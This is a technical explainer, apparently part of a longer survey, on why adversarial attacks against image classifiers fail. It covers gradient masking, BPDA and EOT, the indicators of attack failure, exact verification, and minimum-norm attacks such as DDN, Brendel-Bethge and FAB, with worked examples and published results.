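When a search over ε fails, older versions of Foolbox record an infinite distance, as if the model could withstand any perturbation. But an attack can only give an upper bound on the minimum perturbation, and a failed search may have missed a nearby adversarial example. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers showed that many published defences had stopped the attacks their developers tried without making the models much more robust.

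Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack refutes a defence, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Marro and Lombardi proved a worst-case version of this asymmetry for ReLU networks. Finding weights that make a network robust at even one input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, while the attacker's problem is in NP, a class that complexity theorists believe to be strictly easier. If an easy defence stops every attack, we should therefore suspect that the attacks are weak.

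### A gradient of exactly zero

The linear classifier from the first section has a score of 1.2, weights w = (3, −1, 2) and a smallest sufficient ε of 0.2. If we apply a softmax to two logits, the score and zero, the wrong class has a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.2) = 0.23. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is minus this probability times w, or (−0.69, 0.23, −0.46), and its signs give FGSM the right direction.

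Multiplying the score and the weights by 100 changes no prediction, and the smallest sufficient ε is still 120/600 = 0.2. But the probability of the wrong class is now about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, and the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the probability as zero, which makes every entry of the gradient zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged for every ε, and a search over 1,000 values of ε classifies the original image 1,000 times.

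The failure is abrupt. With a factor of 10 instead of 100, the probability of the wrong class is 0.000006, and FGSM still finds the exact answer. Some later minimum-norm attacks are described as resistant to gradient masking, but no attack can get a direction from a gradient that is exactly zero.

Defensive distillation makes a network's logits about 100 times larger, which can cause an attack's search to fail and make the network look robust. Carlini and Wagner found that the L-BFGS attack works again if the logits are divided by the distillation temperature before the softmax. The same change did not make FGSM work, and they could not explain why.

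### The saturated networks of 2017

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks to be highly saturated, meaning that most units operate where their activation function is flat, for example where a sigmoid outputs almost exactly 0 or 1. Without training on adversarial examples, the networks achieved state-of-the-art results against gradient-based attacks on MNIST and also resisted iterative attacks.

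A few weeks later, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained small networks of their own with the same saturation penalty and measured their accuracy on MNIST:

| Network | No attack | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with a stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, standard | 98% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
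| ReLU, standard | 98.7% | 0.2% | not tested |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the standard network. For 97.9% of the images the whole gradient was zero, so FGSM applied no perturbation. FGSM succeeded on 62% of the other images.

To stabilise the gradient, Brendel and Bethge computed it on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids. A modest reduction in steepness barely changes the activations, which stay close to 0 and 1, but brings the gradient back into a range the computer can represent. They then tested the resulting image on the original network. In the ReLU network the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the logits instead.

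Brendel and Bethge rebuilt the networks without access to the original code and tested only FGSM. So they concluded that the robustness might come from numerical limits, and that Nayebi and Ganguli still had to rule this out.

### Rounding, randomness and long computations

A defence's design can also make gradients useless, even without saturation. Athalye and colleagues call this special case of gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" and describe three ways it arises.

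Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose the linear classifier has b = −0.8 and receives the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which gives a score of 1.2. A defence then rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel does not change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to move in. Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model, including the rounding, on the forward pass but replaces the rounding with a similar differentiable function on the backward pass. The identity function works here because rounding returns roughly its input.

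With BPDA, FGSM moves the input to (0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε, 0.5 − ε). The rounded pixels stay the same until ε exceeds 0.125, when they become (0.25, 0.75, 0.25), the score drops to −0.3 and the prediction changes. The rounding makes this input easier to attack, because the smallest ε that works falls from 0.2 to 0.125. An attack that uses the true gradient still fails at every ε.

Other defences change the image or the network at random on each run. Suppose one pixel's gradient is positive in 60% of the random draws and negative in 40%, always with the same magnitude. An attack that uses one draw moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time, while an attack that averages over 100 draws does so about 2% of the time. Athalye and colleagues use this averaging, called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The averaging is valid because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

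Randomness can also have the opposite effect and make a search over ε underestimate robustness. If a randomised classifier gets an image wrong 1% of the time even without an attack, a search over a grid of ε values has a 63% chance of hitting such an error within the first 100 tries, and it then records a meaninglessly small distance. A found example proves a weakness only if the classifier gives the same answer again. Athalye and colleagues therefore also reported results in which an attack on a randomised defence counts only if it succeeds ten times out of ten. According to the Foolbox FAQ, even an apparently deterministic model can give different answers at different times very close to its decision boundary, because some floating-point sums vary slightly from run to run. This especially affects minimum-norm attacks, since they aim for the boundary.

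Finally, some defences feed the image through a network many times before classifying it, for example to remove the perturbation. The gradient through this long computation tends to vanish or explode. An attack can avoid differentiating through the cleaning step by searching only among images that the step leaves unchanged.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine argued for robustness against whitebox attacks, and none gave a proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six completely and one partially. For four of the seven, the original and the new accuracy under attack were:

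| Defence | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image first, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding made the defence worse because the network had trained against a weak attack and remained vulnerable to a stronger one.

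Random resizing's developers had considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over the random choices made it practical. The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning, another randomised defence, used only a single gradient step. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

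The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that a generative network can produce. The attack fooled it on 45% of the images. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, which were adversarial training with PGD and a variant of it.

They also list symptoms of masked gradients. A single-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or a blackbox attack better than a whitebox one, although extra steps and information should never make an attack weaker. Random sampling may find adversarial examples within a budget where the gradient attack finds none. The success rate may stop rising as the budget grows, or stay below 100% when the budget is unlimited. The thermometer encoding paper had already reported such a symptom, since a blackbox attack using examples made for a different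 model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the whitebox attack reduced it only to 80%.

A minimum-norm attack tests for the last symptom without extra work, because it has no fixed budget. In ℓ∞, a perturbation of size 1 can turn any image into any other, so an adversarial example always exists, and any failure to find one is due to the attack rather than the model's robustness. But the failure doesn't show what went wrong in the attack. On the ellipse, for example, searched FGSM fails at every ε from the input (3, 0.1), even though the gradient there is accurate and BIM succeeds with it.

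Checking the gradient for zeros and infinities is not a reliable test either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) examines classifiers with a fully differentiable front end added. On 500 images from each of three datasets, a 50-step PGD attack produced no infinite or undefined gradients, and only 10% to 30% of the gradient's entries were below 0.01 in absolute value. The gradient values were more skewed than an ordinary model's, with extremes one or two orders of magnitude larger, but they showed no sign of a numerical fault.

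### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such symptoms into automatic tests that examine the attack's run instead of only its result. Each test has a matching repair:

| Indicator | Condition | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws |
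| Silent success | The last point of the run is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best point of the run |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last 10 steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the substitute model on which the attack ran, but not the real one | Attack all parts of the defence |
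| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

Silent success, in which an attack crosses the boundary but ends on the original side and is recorded as a failure, was a new finding. It could happen in the PGD implementations of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most widely used attack libraries, because they all returned the final point of the run. Pintor and colleagues fix this with a small wrapper that keeps the best point. Foolbox's older searches avoided the problem because they kept the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far.

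In the recommended procedure, the user first checks the first two indicators on about ten images, because attacking the full test set is pointless if the gradients are useless. The user then runs the attack, checks the other indicators, makes the repairs and repeats the attack on the affected images.

Pintor and colleagues tested the procedure on seven defences, most of which earlier work had already broken, using 100 test images for each. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST, in ℓ∞. The table gives robust accuracy under the original attack and after the repairs:

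| Defence | Original | Repaired | Indicators that the original attack triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained attack failure |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure |
| Input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
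| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure |
| A detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure |
| JPEG compression | 85% | 1% | Unavailable gradients |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure |

As controls, they attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Robust accuracy was 0% and 48%, and no indicator responded to either.

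The JPEG defence compresses each image before classifying it. Compression is not differentiable, so the defence's developers ran DeepFool on the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. Robust accuracy was still 74%. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary of the network it attacks, and even a slight difference between two models can put such an image back on the correct side. The smallest perturbation is therefore a good measure of robustness for the model it was computed on, but it works poorly as an attack on a different model. The repaired attack approximates the compression with BPDA and maximises the model's confidence in the wrong class.

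Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two different losses. Their results show that an automatic step size can fix some failed attacks, but not those where the loss gives the wrong direction. The ensemble defence had seemed robust only because its developers used 10 steps of PGD, and APGD reduced its accuracy to 0% with either loss. On the distilled network, APGD left accuracy at 99% with the cross-entropy loss but reduced it to 0% with a loss based on differences between logits. On the *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* detector, the cross-entropy loss worked better, reducing accuracy to 3%, compared with 68% for the logit loss.

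They then applied APGD to six newer defences, five of them listed on RobustBench. The unconstrained attack failed on between 2 and 10 of 10 images for each defence, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because an attack that gets stuck with no limit on perturbation size may still do well at 8/255. The failures are a reason to look for a better attack, but they don't show that the published accuracy is wrong. Passing every indicator doesn't guarantee robustness either. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of error but can't prove that there are no others.

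### How summaries hide failures

A user of a minimum-norm attack often reports one average distance, and the treatment of failures can change it completely. Suppose a model misclassifies the first of five images without any attack, the attack finds distances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 for the next three, and it fails on the last. Foolbox's older versions record these results as 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and infinity. The same five results then support several different summaries:

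| Summary | Distance |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five | infinite |
| Mean without the failed image | 0.028 |
| Mean without the failed and the misclassified image | 0.037 |
| Median of all five | 0.03 |
| Median without the misclassified image | 0.045 |

Leaving out the failures is misleading because the images on which an attack fails are often the most robust. Suppose a stronger attack finds the same three distances and also succeeds on the last image, at 0.09. The mean over the successes rises from 0.037 to 0.05, so the better attack makes the model look more robust. Carlini and Wagner report means over successes in their main results, with the success rate beside each one. For the hardest target class on CIFAR-10, FGSM's mean distance of 0.34 is an average over 1% of the images.

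Counting misclassified images as having a distance of zero combines ordinary accuracy with robustness. A model that gets every image right and has a distance of 0.04 on each has the same mean as a model that gets a fifth of the images wrong and has a distance of 0.05 on the rest. Leaving out misclassified images means that two models are tested on different images. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner attacked only images that the network classified correctly, because its many ordinary errors would otherwise have made the attacks seem stronger than they were.

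The median is often the safer choice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* mentions both the mean and the median as common measures. The median over all images is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, and it stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of them. But it doesn't show whether the attack failed narrowly or completely on the rest, and a masked gradient can raise it, as it can any other summary.

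The robustness–perturbation curve keeps this information. An image on which the attack fails counts as correctly classified at every ε, so the curve is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. The true curve must fall to zero as ε grows, but this one levels off at the attack's failure rate, which is 20% in the example.

### Comparisons with the true minimum

Even without gradient masking, an attack can miss the closest adversarial example. In a 2017 study by Carlini and colleagues, an attack on a small network came within about 12% of the true minimum distance. The study computed that minimum with Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. A binary search over distances narrows the minimum down to a precision of 0.001.

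The test used ten MNIST digits and all nine wrong labels for each, 90 problems in total. On the ordinary network in ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of them. On those 38, the average distance was 0.042 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.038 for the true minimum, and the average gap was about 12%. Over all 90 problems the average gap is about 6%, but it is smaller only because the best distance found so far, often the attack's own, counts as the minimum for the unfinished problems.

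When the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for others too. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. Gradient descent had started by moving away from the closest adversarial example. A small first step towards the true solution made it converge there, but a random first step hardly helped. Restarting from random points, a common remedy for local minima, would have achieved little on this network.

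The attack gave almost the right ratio between the two networks' minimum distances, because it overestimated both by similar proportions. On the 35 problems that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, and the attack's average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18. On 7 of those problems, however, adversarial training reduced the true minimum, by 12.8% on average.

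Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact answers possible for larger networks. They wrote the network as a set of linear constraints plus variables that can only be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input x between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, the output y must satisfy

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≤ u·a, with a equal to 0 or 1

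The constraints force y = x if a is 1 and y = 0 if a is 0. A standard solver can then find an adversarial example within the budget or prove that none exists. This method found minimum perturbations two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

The table compares the exact robust accuracy with the estimate from PGD, for four MNIST networks of the same shape, each tested at a different ℓ∞ budget:

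| Budget | PGD | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

At the largest budget, PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Most of the images for which it missed an existing adversarial example had a minimum perturbation only slightly smaller than the budget. PGD starts from a random point and succeeds only if that point leads downhill to an adversarial example. Few starting points do when the minimum perturbation is close to the budget. Tjeng and colleagues noted that someone could exploit this by training a network so that as many minimum perturbations as possible lie just below the budget. The network would seem robust to PGD but still be vulnerable.

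A search over budgets would probably find many of these examples at a slightly larger ε. For example, it might record 0.42 for an image whose true minimum is 0.39. Robust accuracy at 0.4 would still be too high, but the list of distances would show many images just beyond the budget, where a small error in the attack matters most.

These gaps are small compared with those from gradient masking, where robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. On small networks with useful gradients, the distances found by the best attacks also closely track the true minimum from image to image. Marro and Lombardi report an average R² above 0.99 between the distances from their pool of seven attacks and the exact ones. The exact studies therefore support using attacks to measure robustness, but only for networks with useful gradients.

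### Why exact search does not scale

Each ReLU that can be either on or off within the perturbation budget adds a binary variable, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The solver can skip most of these, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues could verify only networks with a few hundred units.

Tjeng and colleagues handled a network with 107,496 ReLUs by first proving that most units can't switch within the perturbation budget and so need no variable in the solver. The solving time depends strongly on how many units might still switch. Two MNIST networks of the same shape, with 4,804 ReLUs each, had on average 121 and 546 such units, and took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image. The solver also has to rule out every wrong class that can't be excluded in advance. For a network with just 500 ReLUs, it could exclude none in advance, took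 312 seconds per image on average, and hit the 20-minute limit on 16% of the images.

The largest network took only 15 seconds per image, but it had been trained for provable robustness, which leaves few units able to switch between active and inactive. It also misclassified 73% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images. Success on that network is weak evidence of success on an accurate network of the same size with ordinary training.

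### Remedies

Researchers can't compute exact answers for most models, so they have to make attacks fail less often. One way is to run several attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image, as Rauber and colleagues advised in 2017. Athalye and colleagues recommend the same for a fixed perturbation budget and stress that the results must be combined image by image. Suppose a model classifies five images correctly, one attack fools the first two and another fools the next two. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, so choosing the better of the two averages also gives 60%. Combining them for each image gives 20%. AutoAttack and the attack ensembles of 2026 follow this rule, but their results are still only upper bounds.

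Combining attacks helps most if they fail for different reasons. Ten attacks that use the cross-entropy gradient will all fail on a saturated softmax, but an attack that uses only the predicted class cannot fail in this way. The best-known example is the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that makes the prediction correct again. Because the starting image is already misclassified, the attack always returns a finite distance. Rauber and colleagues say it finds perturbations as small as those of the best gradient-based attacks, but it needs many more queries, since each query reveals only whether one point is adversarial.

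When a model's own gradients are useless, Foolbox can also build a composite model, which takes its predictions from that model and its gradients from another network. If the gradients came from a less saturated copy, searched FGSM would do what Brendel and Bethge did by hand and test every ε on the real network. According to Foolbox, without such a substitute its gradient attacks do nothing if a model has no gradient.

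The most demanding remedy is to design an attack for each defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that even the best existing attacks are not enough with default settings, because their developers tuned them against earlier defences. It recommends that developers of a new defence ask why it might stop an attack, then try to build one that gets past it. The evaluation in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) combines all of these ideas. It uses attacks based on gradients, scores, decisions and transfer from other models, in several norms, and adds one that exploits the structure of the new model.

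Researchers did not follow this advice consistently. Pintor and colleagues count 13 defences published after the 2019 guide whose evaluations were found to be wrong by later work. Their own repairs are partly automatic. Software can keep the best point, add iterations or average over random draws, but a person who understands the defence still has to choose a loss that avoids bad local minima or covers every part of the defence. An attack that sets its own step size removes one source of error, but the user still has to choose the loss.

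## Adjusting the perturbation size during the run (2018–2021)

The Carlini–Wagner attack restarts from the original image for every value of c, and Foolbox's searched PGD does the same for every ε. Each restart discards most of the previous run's information about the direction of the boundary.

DDN, the Brendel–Bethge attack, FAB and FMN, all published between 2018 and 2021, avoid this outer search. Each one adjusts the size of the perturbation during the run according to whether the current image fools the classifier, and uses the gradient to adjust its direction. They need tens or hundreds of gradient steps, while Carlini–Wagner needs tens of thousands.

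### DDN: a radius that grows and shrinks

DDN stands for Decoupled Direction and Norm. Rony and colleagues started from the fact that a fixed budget makes the attacker's problem easier. If the perturbation may not be longer than ε, the attack can take a gradient step and then shorten the perturbation to ε. No such simple projection exists for the condition that the prediction must change. DDN therefore always works at some radius ε and adjusts the radius as it goes. One iteration works like this:

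1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scale it to length 1, multiply it by the step size α and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the current image (before this step) fools the classifier, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If it does not, multiply ε by 1 + γ. The default γ is 0.05.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its ℓ2 length is exactly ε.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range and, if the result has to be an ordinary image file, round them to 8-bit values.

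DDN starts with a radius of 1 and lowers the step size α from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve. After the last iteration, it returns the closest adversarial example it found.

DDN scales the gradient to length 1, so only its direction matters. DDN can therefore make progress even where a confident classifier's cross-entropy loss is nearly flat, a problem Carlini and Wagner had avoided by using logits. A gradient of exactly zero still stops the attack.

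The input (3, 0.1) on the ellipse, where FGSM fails at every ε, makes a good test. The nearest boundary point is at an ℓ2 distance of 1.003. In a run of 100 iterations, α stays within 1% of its starting value for the first six, so the table holds it at 1:

| Iteration | Radius ε | Point | Score f | Fools the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | (1.959, −0.039) | −0.156 | yes |
| 2 | 0.998 | (2.003, 0.071) | 0.032 | no |
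| 3 | 1.047 | (1.956, 0.011) | −0.172 | yes |
| 4 | 0.995 | (2.006, 0.046) | 0.034 | no |
| 5 | 1.045 | (1.958, 0.024) | −0.164 | yes |
| 6 | 0.993 | (2.009, 0.039) | 0.044 | no |

The original input does not fool the classifier, so the radius first grows from 1 to 1.05. The attack succeeds at that radius, fails at the next, smaller one, and keeps alternating. The successful radius still shrinks slowly, because one decrease and one increase multiply it by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975. It reaches the true minimum in just under 40 iterations. A smaller γ would make the search finer but slower.

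Rony and colleagues derived γ from the image format. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image changes one pixel by 1/255, and because of rounding, the radius has to fall below 1.5/255 to find it. If the radius starts at 1 and every iteration succeeds, it is (1 − γ)ᴷ after K iterations. For K = 100, this is small enough only if γ is at least about 0.05. A starting radius far above the minimum perturbation uses up many of these iterations. If the minimum is 0.05, the radius needs about 59 successes in a row to shrink that far, which leaves 41 of the 100 iterations for improving the direction.

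### DDN's results

Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance over the successful attacks and the time taken to attack all 1,000 images on the same graphics card. They did not time DeepFool, because the Foolbox version ran on a CPU.

| Dataset | DDN, 100 iterations | Carlini–Wagner, full search | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.46 (1.5 s) | 1.40 (857 s) | 1.97 |
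| CIFAR-10 | 0.150 (4.7 s) | 0.154 (1,793 s) | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | 0.383 (594 s) | 0.469 (127,756 s) | 0.380 |

DDN came within 5% of Carlini–Wagner on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets, using a small fraction of the computation. DDN failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images with 100 iterations and on none with 300.

Rony and colleagues concluded that DDN found smaller perturbations on average than both older attacks on ImageNet. Against DeepFool, this is true only when DDN runs for 300 iterations or more. DeepFool also had the lower median, 0.27 against 0.32 for DDN even after 1,000 iterations, but large perturbations on some images raised its average.

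DDN's advantage was clearer when the attack had to reach the hardest target class. With 1,000 iterations on ImageNet, its average distance was 1.22, compared with the 2.22 that Carlini and Wagner reported.

DDN's speed made it practical to train on its adversarial examples. Rony and colleagues ran 100 iterations of DDN for every training step and capped the perturbations at a length of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had a robust accuracy of 67.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained with PGD. The comparison favours DDN because Madry and colleagues had trained their network against ℓ∞ perturbations.

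### Brendel–Bethge: along the boundary from the wrong side

DDN still starts at the original image, where a defended model's gradients may be useless. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) proposed an attack that starts from an image the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original. The idea comes from the Boundary Attack of *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, but the new attack uses gradients to choose its steps, so it needs far fewer steps. It mostly stays near the boundary, where Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable.

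In their experiments, the starting point was the nearest image in the dataset that the model put in a different class. A binary search of up to 10 steps along the line to the original image then finds a point close to the boundary. From there, every iteration computes two things at the current point x̃: the difference between the logits, adv(x̃), which is zero on the boundary, and its gradient b. It then looks for the step δ that solves

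minimise ‖x − x̃ − δ‖ₚ subject to bᵀδ = −adv(x̃), ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r and x̃ + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The step should bring the image as close as possible to the original x while keeping it on the boundary predicted from the gradient and within the valid pixel range. (The paper prints the first condition without the minus sign.) The limit r, called the trust region, keeps the step short enough for the prediction to hold. Because the attack minimises the distance itself, it has no penalty weight c and no budget.

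Solving this small problem at every step would be slow with standard software, so Brendel and colleagues wrote special solvers for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

In the ellipse example, the original input is (2, 2) and the attack starts from (0, 0), which lies in the other class. The binary search finds (0.894, 0.894), at an ℓ2 distance of 1.564. With r = 0.09, which limits each step to a length of 0.3, the next points are (1.185, 0.822), (1.462, 0.706) and (1.348, 0.742), at distances of 1.432, 1.402 and 1.417. The distance then settles at the true minimum of 1.419. Two of the earlier distances are below this minimum because the boundary curves away from its tangent, so those points land slightly outside the ellipse, where the classifier is still correct. A working implementation therefore has to aim slightly past the predicted boundary.

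Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on six models, with 1,000 images each. For every attack they tried up to 96 settings with five repetitions. These are the median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training (Madry) | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
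| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (Madry) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The attack from Brendel and colleagues improved on DDN by a large margin on the MNIST networks with adversarial training and the provable defence, and by a small margin on CIFAR-10. PGD needs a budget, so in ℓ∞ they compared robust accuracy at one budget per model. On ResNet-50, their attack left 37.0% of the images correctly classified and PGD left 51.0%. On the CIFAR-10 network, the two differed by 0.1 percentage points. The largest gains were in ℓ1 and ℓ0, for which few good attacks existed. On the MNIST network from Madry and colleagues, the new attack's median ℓ1 distance was about a fifth of that of EAD, an ℓ1 variant of Carlini–Wagner.

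The ℓ2 version came close to its final result after about 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. The paper's query counts exclude finding a starting image, which requires a set of images and the model's predictions for them.

### FAB: DeepFool with a pull towards the original

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which keeps DeepFool's linearisation and choice of the nearest class and adds a pull back towards the original image. FAB works in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduced a related attack that quickly reaches the decision boundary and then moves along it to reduce the perturbation.

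In each iteration, FAB replaces the boundary with a flat surface, as DeepFool does, and projects two points onto it: the current point xᵢ and the original input x. If δᵢ and δₓ are the steps that take each of them to the surface, the next point is

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)(xᵢ + ηδᵢ) + α(x + ηδₓ)

clipped to the valid range. The factor η is a small overshoot, 1.05 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The weight α is computed from the two distances:

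α = min( ‖δᵢ‖ / (‖δᵢ‖ + ‖δₓ‖), α_max )

When the current point is close to the boundary, α is small and the attack relies mostly on the projection from that point, because the linearisation is accurate only nearby. When the current point is further away, the original input gets more weight, up to the limit α_max of 0.1.

If the new point fools the classifier, FAB records it and moves 10% of the way back to the original input. It continues from there, so a single run can find progressively shorter perturbations. At the end, FAB uses three forward passes to search the line between the best example and the original, which shortens the perturbation a little more. FAB can also restart from random points near the original input.

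Starting from (2, 2) in the ellipse example, FAB's third iteration crosses the boundary at (1.550, 0.628), a distance of 1.444 from the start. DeepFool's final distance was 1.475. The backward step then reduces FAB's distance to 1.300, which puts the point outside the ellipse again, and the next iteration crosses the boundary at a distance of 1.435. Later iterations bring the distance closer to 1.419.

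FAB also corrects how DeepFool handles the pixel range. For example, a linear classifier with w = (3, −1, 2) and b = 0.4 gives the input (0.1, 0.5, 0.5) a score of 1.2. In ℓ∞, DeepFool computes a change of 0.2 for every pixel, but the first pixel can only fall by 0.1 before it reaches zero, so the score is still 0.3 after clipping. FAB includes this limit in the projection. Lowering the first pixel to zero reduces the score by 0.3, and changing the other two by 0.3 each removes the remaining 0.9. The result, (0, 0.8, 0.2), lies exactly on the boundary. For real images, the projection takes about as long as sorting the pixels.

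### FAB's results

Croce and Hein attacked three networks each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet with fewer classes. One network of each three had ordinary training, one had adversarial training in ℓ∞ and one in ℓ2. They measured robust accuracy at five budgets per network and norm. The table shows the averages for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a lower figure means a stronger attack:

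| Norm | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) or EAD (ℓ1) | PGD, 100 restarts | FAB, 10 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 58.8% | not tested | 46.1% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| ℓ2 | 56.1% | 45.1% | 44.9% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| ℓ1 | not tested | 35.8% | 49.5% | 33.3% | 29.5% |

Most of FAB's ℓ2 advantage comes from the MNIST network from Madry and colleagues. Without it, FAB's average is 39.6% and Carlini–Wagner's is 40.9%, so the lead shrinks from 9.5 percentage points to 1.3. On the simplified ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and FAB was stronger in ℓ1. FAB's one clear failure was on the Madry MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.325, where it left 81.3% of the images correctly classified after 100 restarts, while PGD left 64.7%.

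On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with 10 restarts took 1,209 seconds and Carlini–Wagner took 3,691. PGD took 31,900 seconds in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but that covers 100 restarts at each of the five budgets. Croce and Hein acknowledge that PGD could save time by skipping images it had already broken at a smaller budget, but say FAB with 10 restarts would still be much faster.

Croce and Hein proved that multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change FAB's result, for the same reason that it doesn't change DeepFool's. This matters for one defended CIFAR-10 network, whose developers reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% at 8/255, measured using PGD with their own loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, PGD left accuracy at 90.2%. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced it to 12.9%, and with a larger step size to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling. To get close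 to that with PGD, a user would have had to find both the right scale and the right step size.

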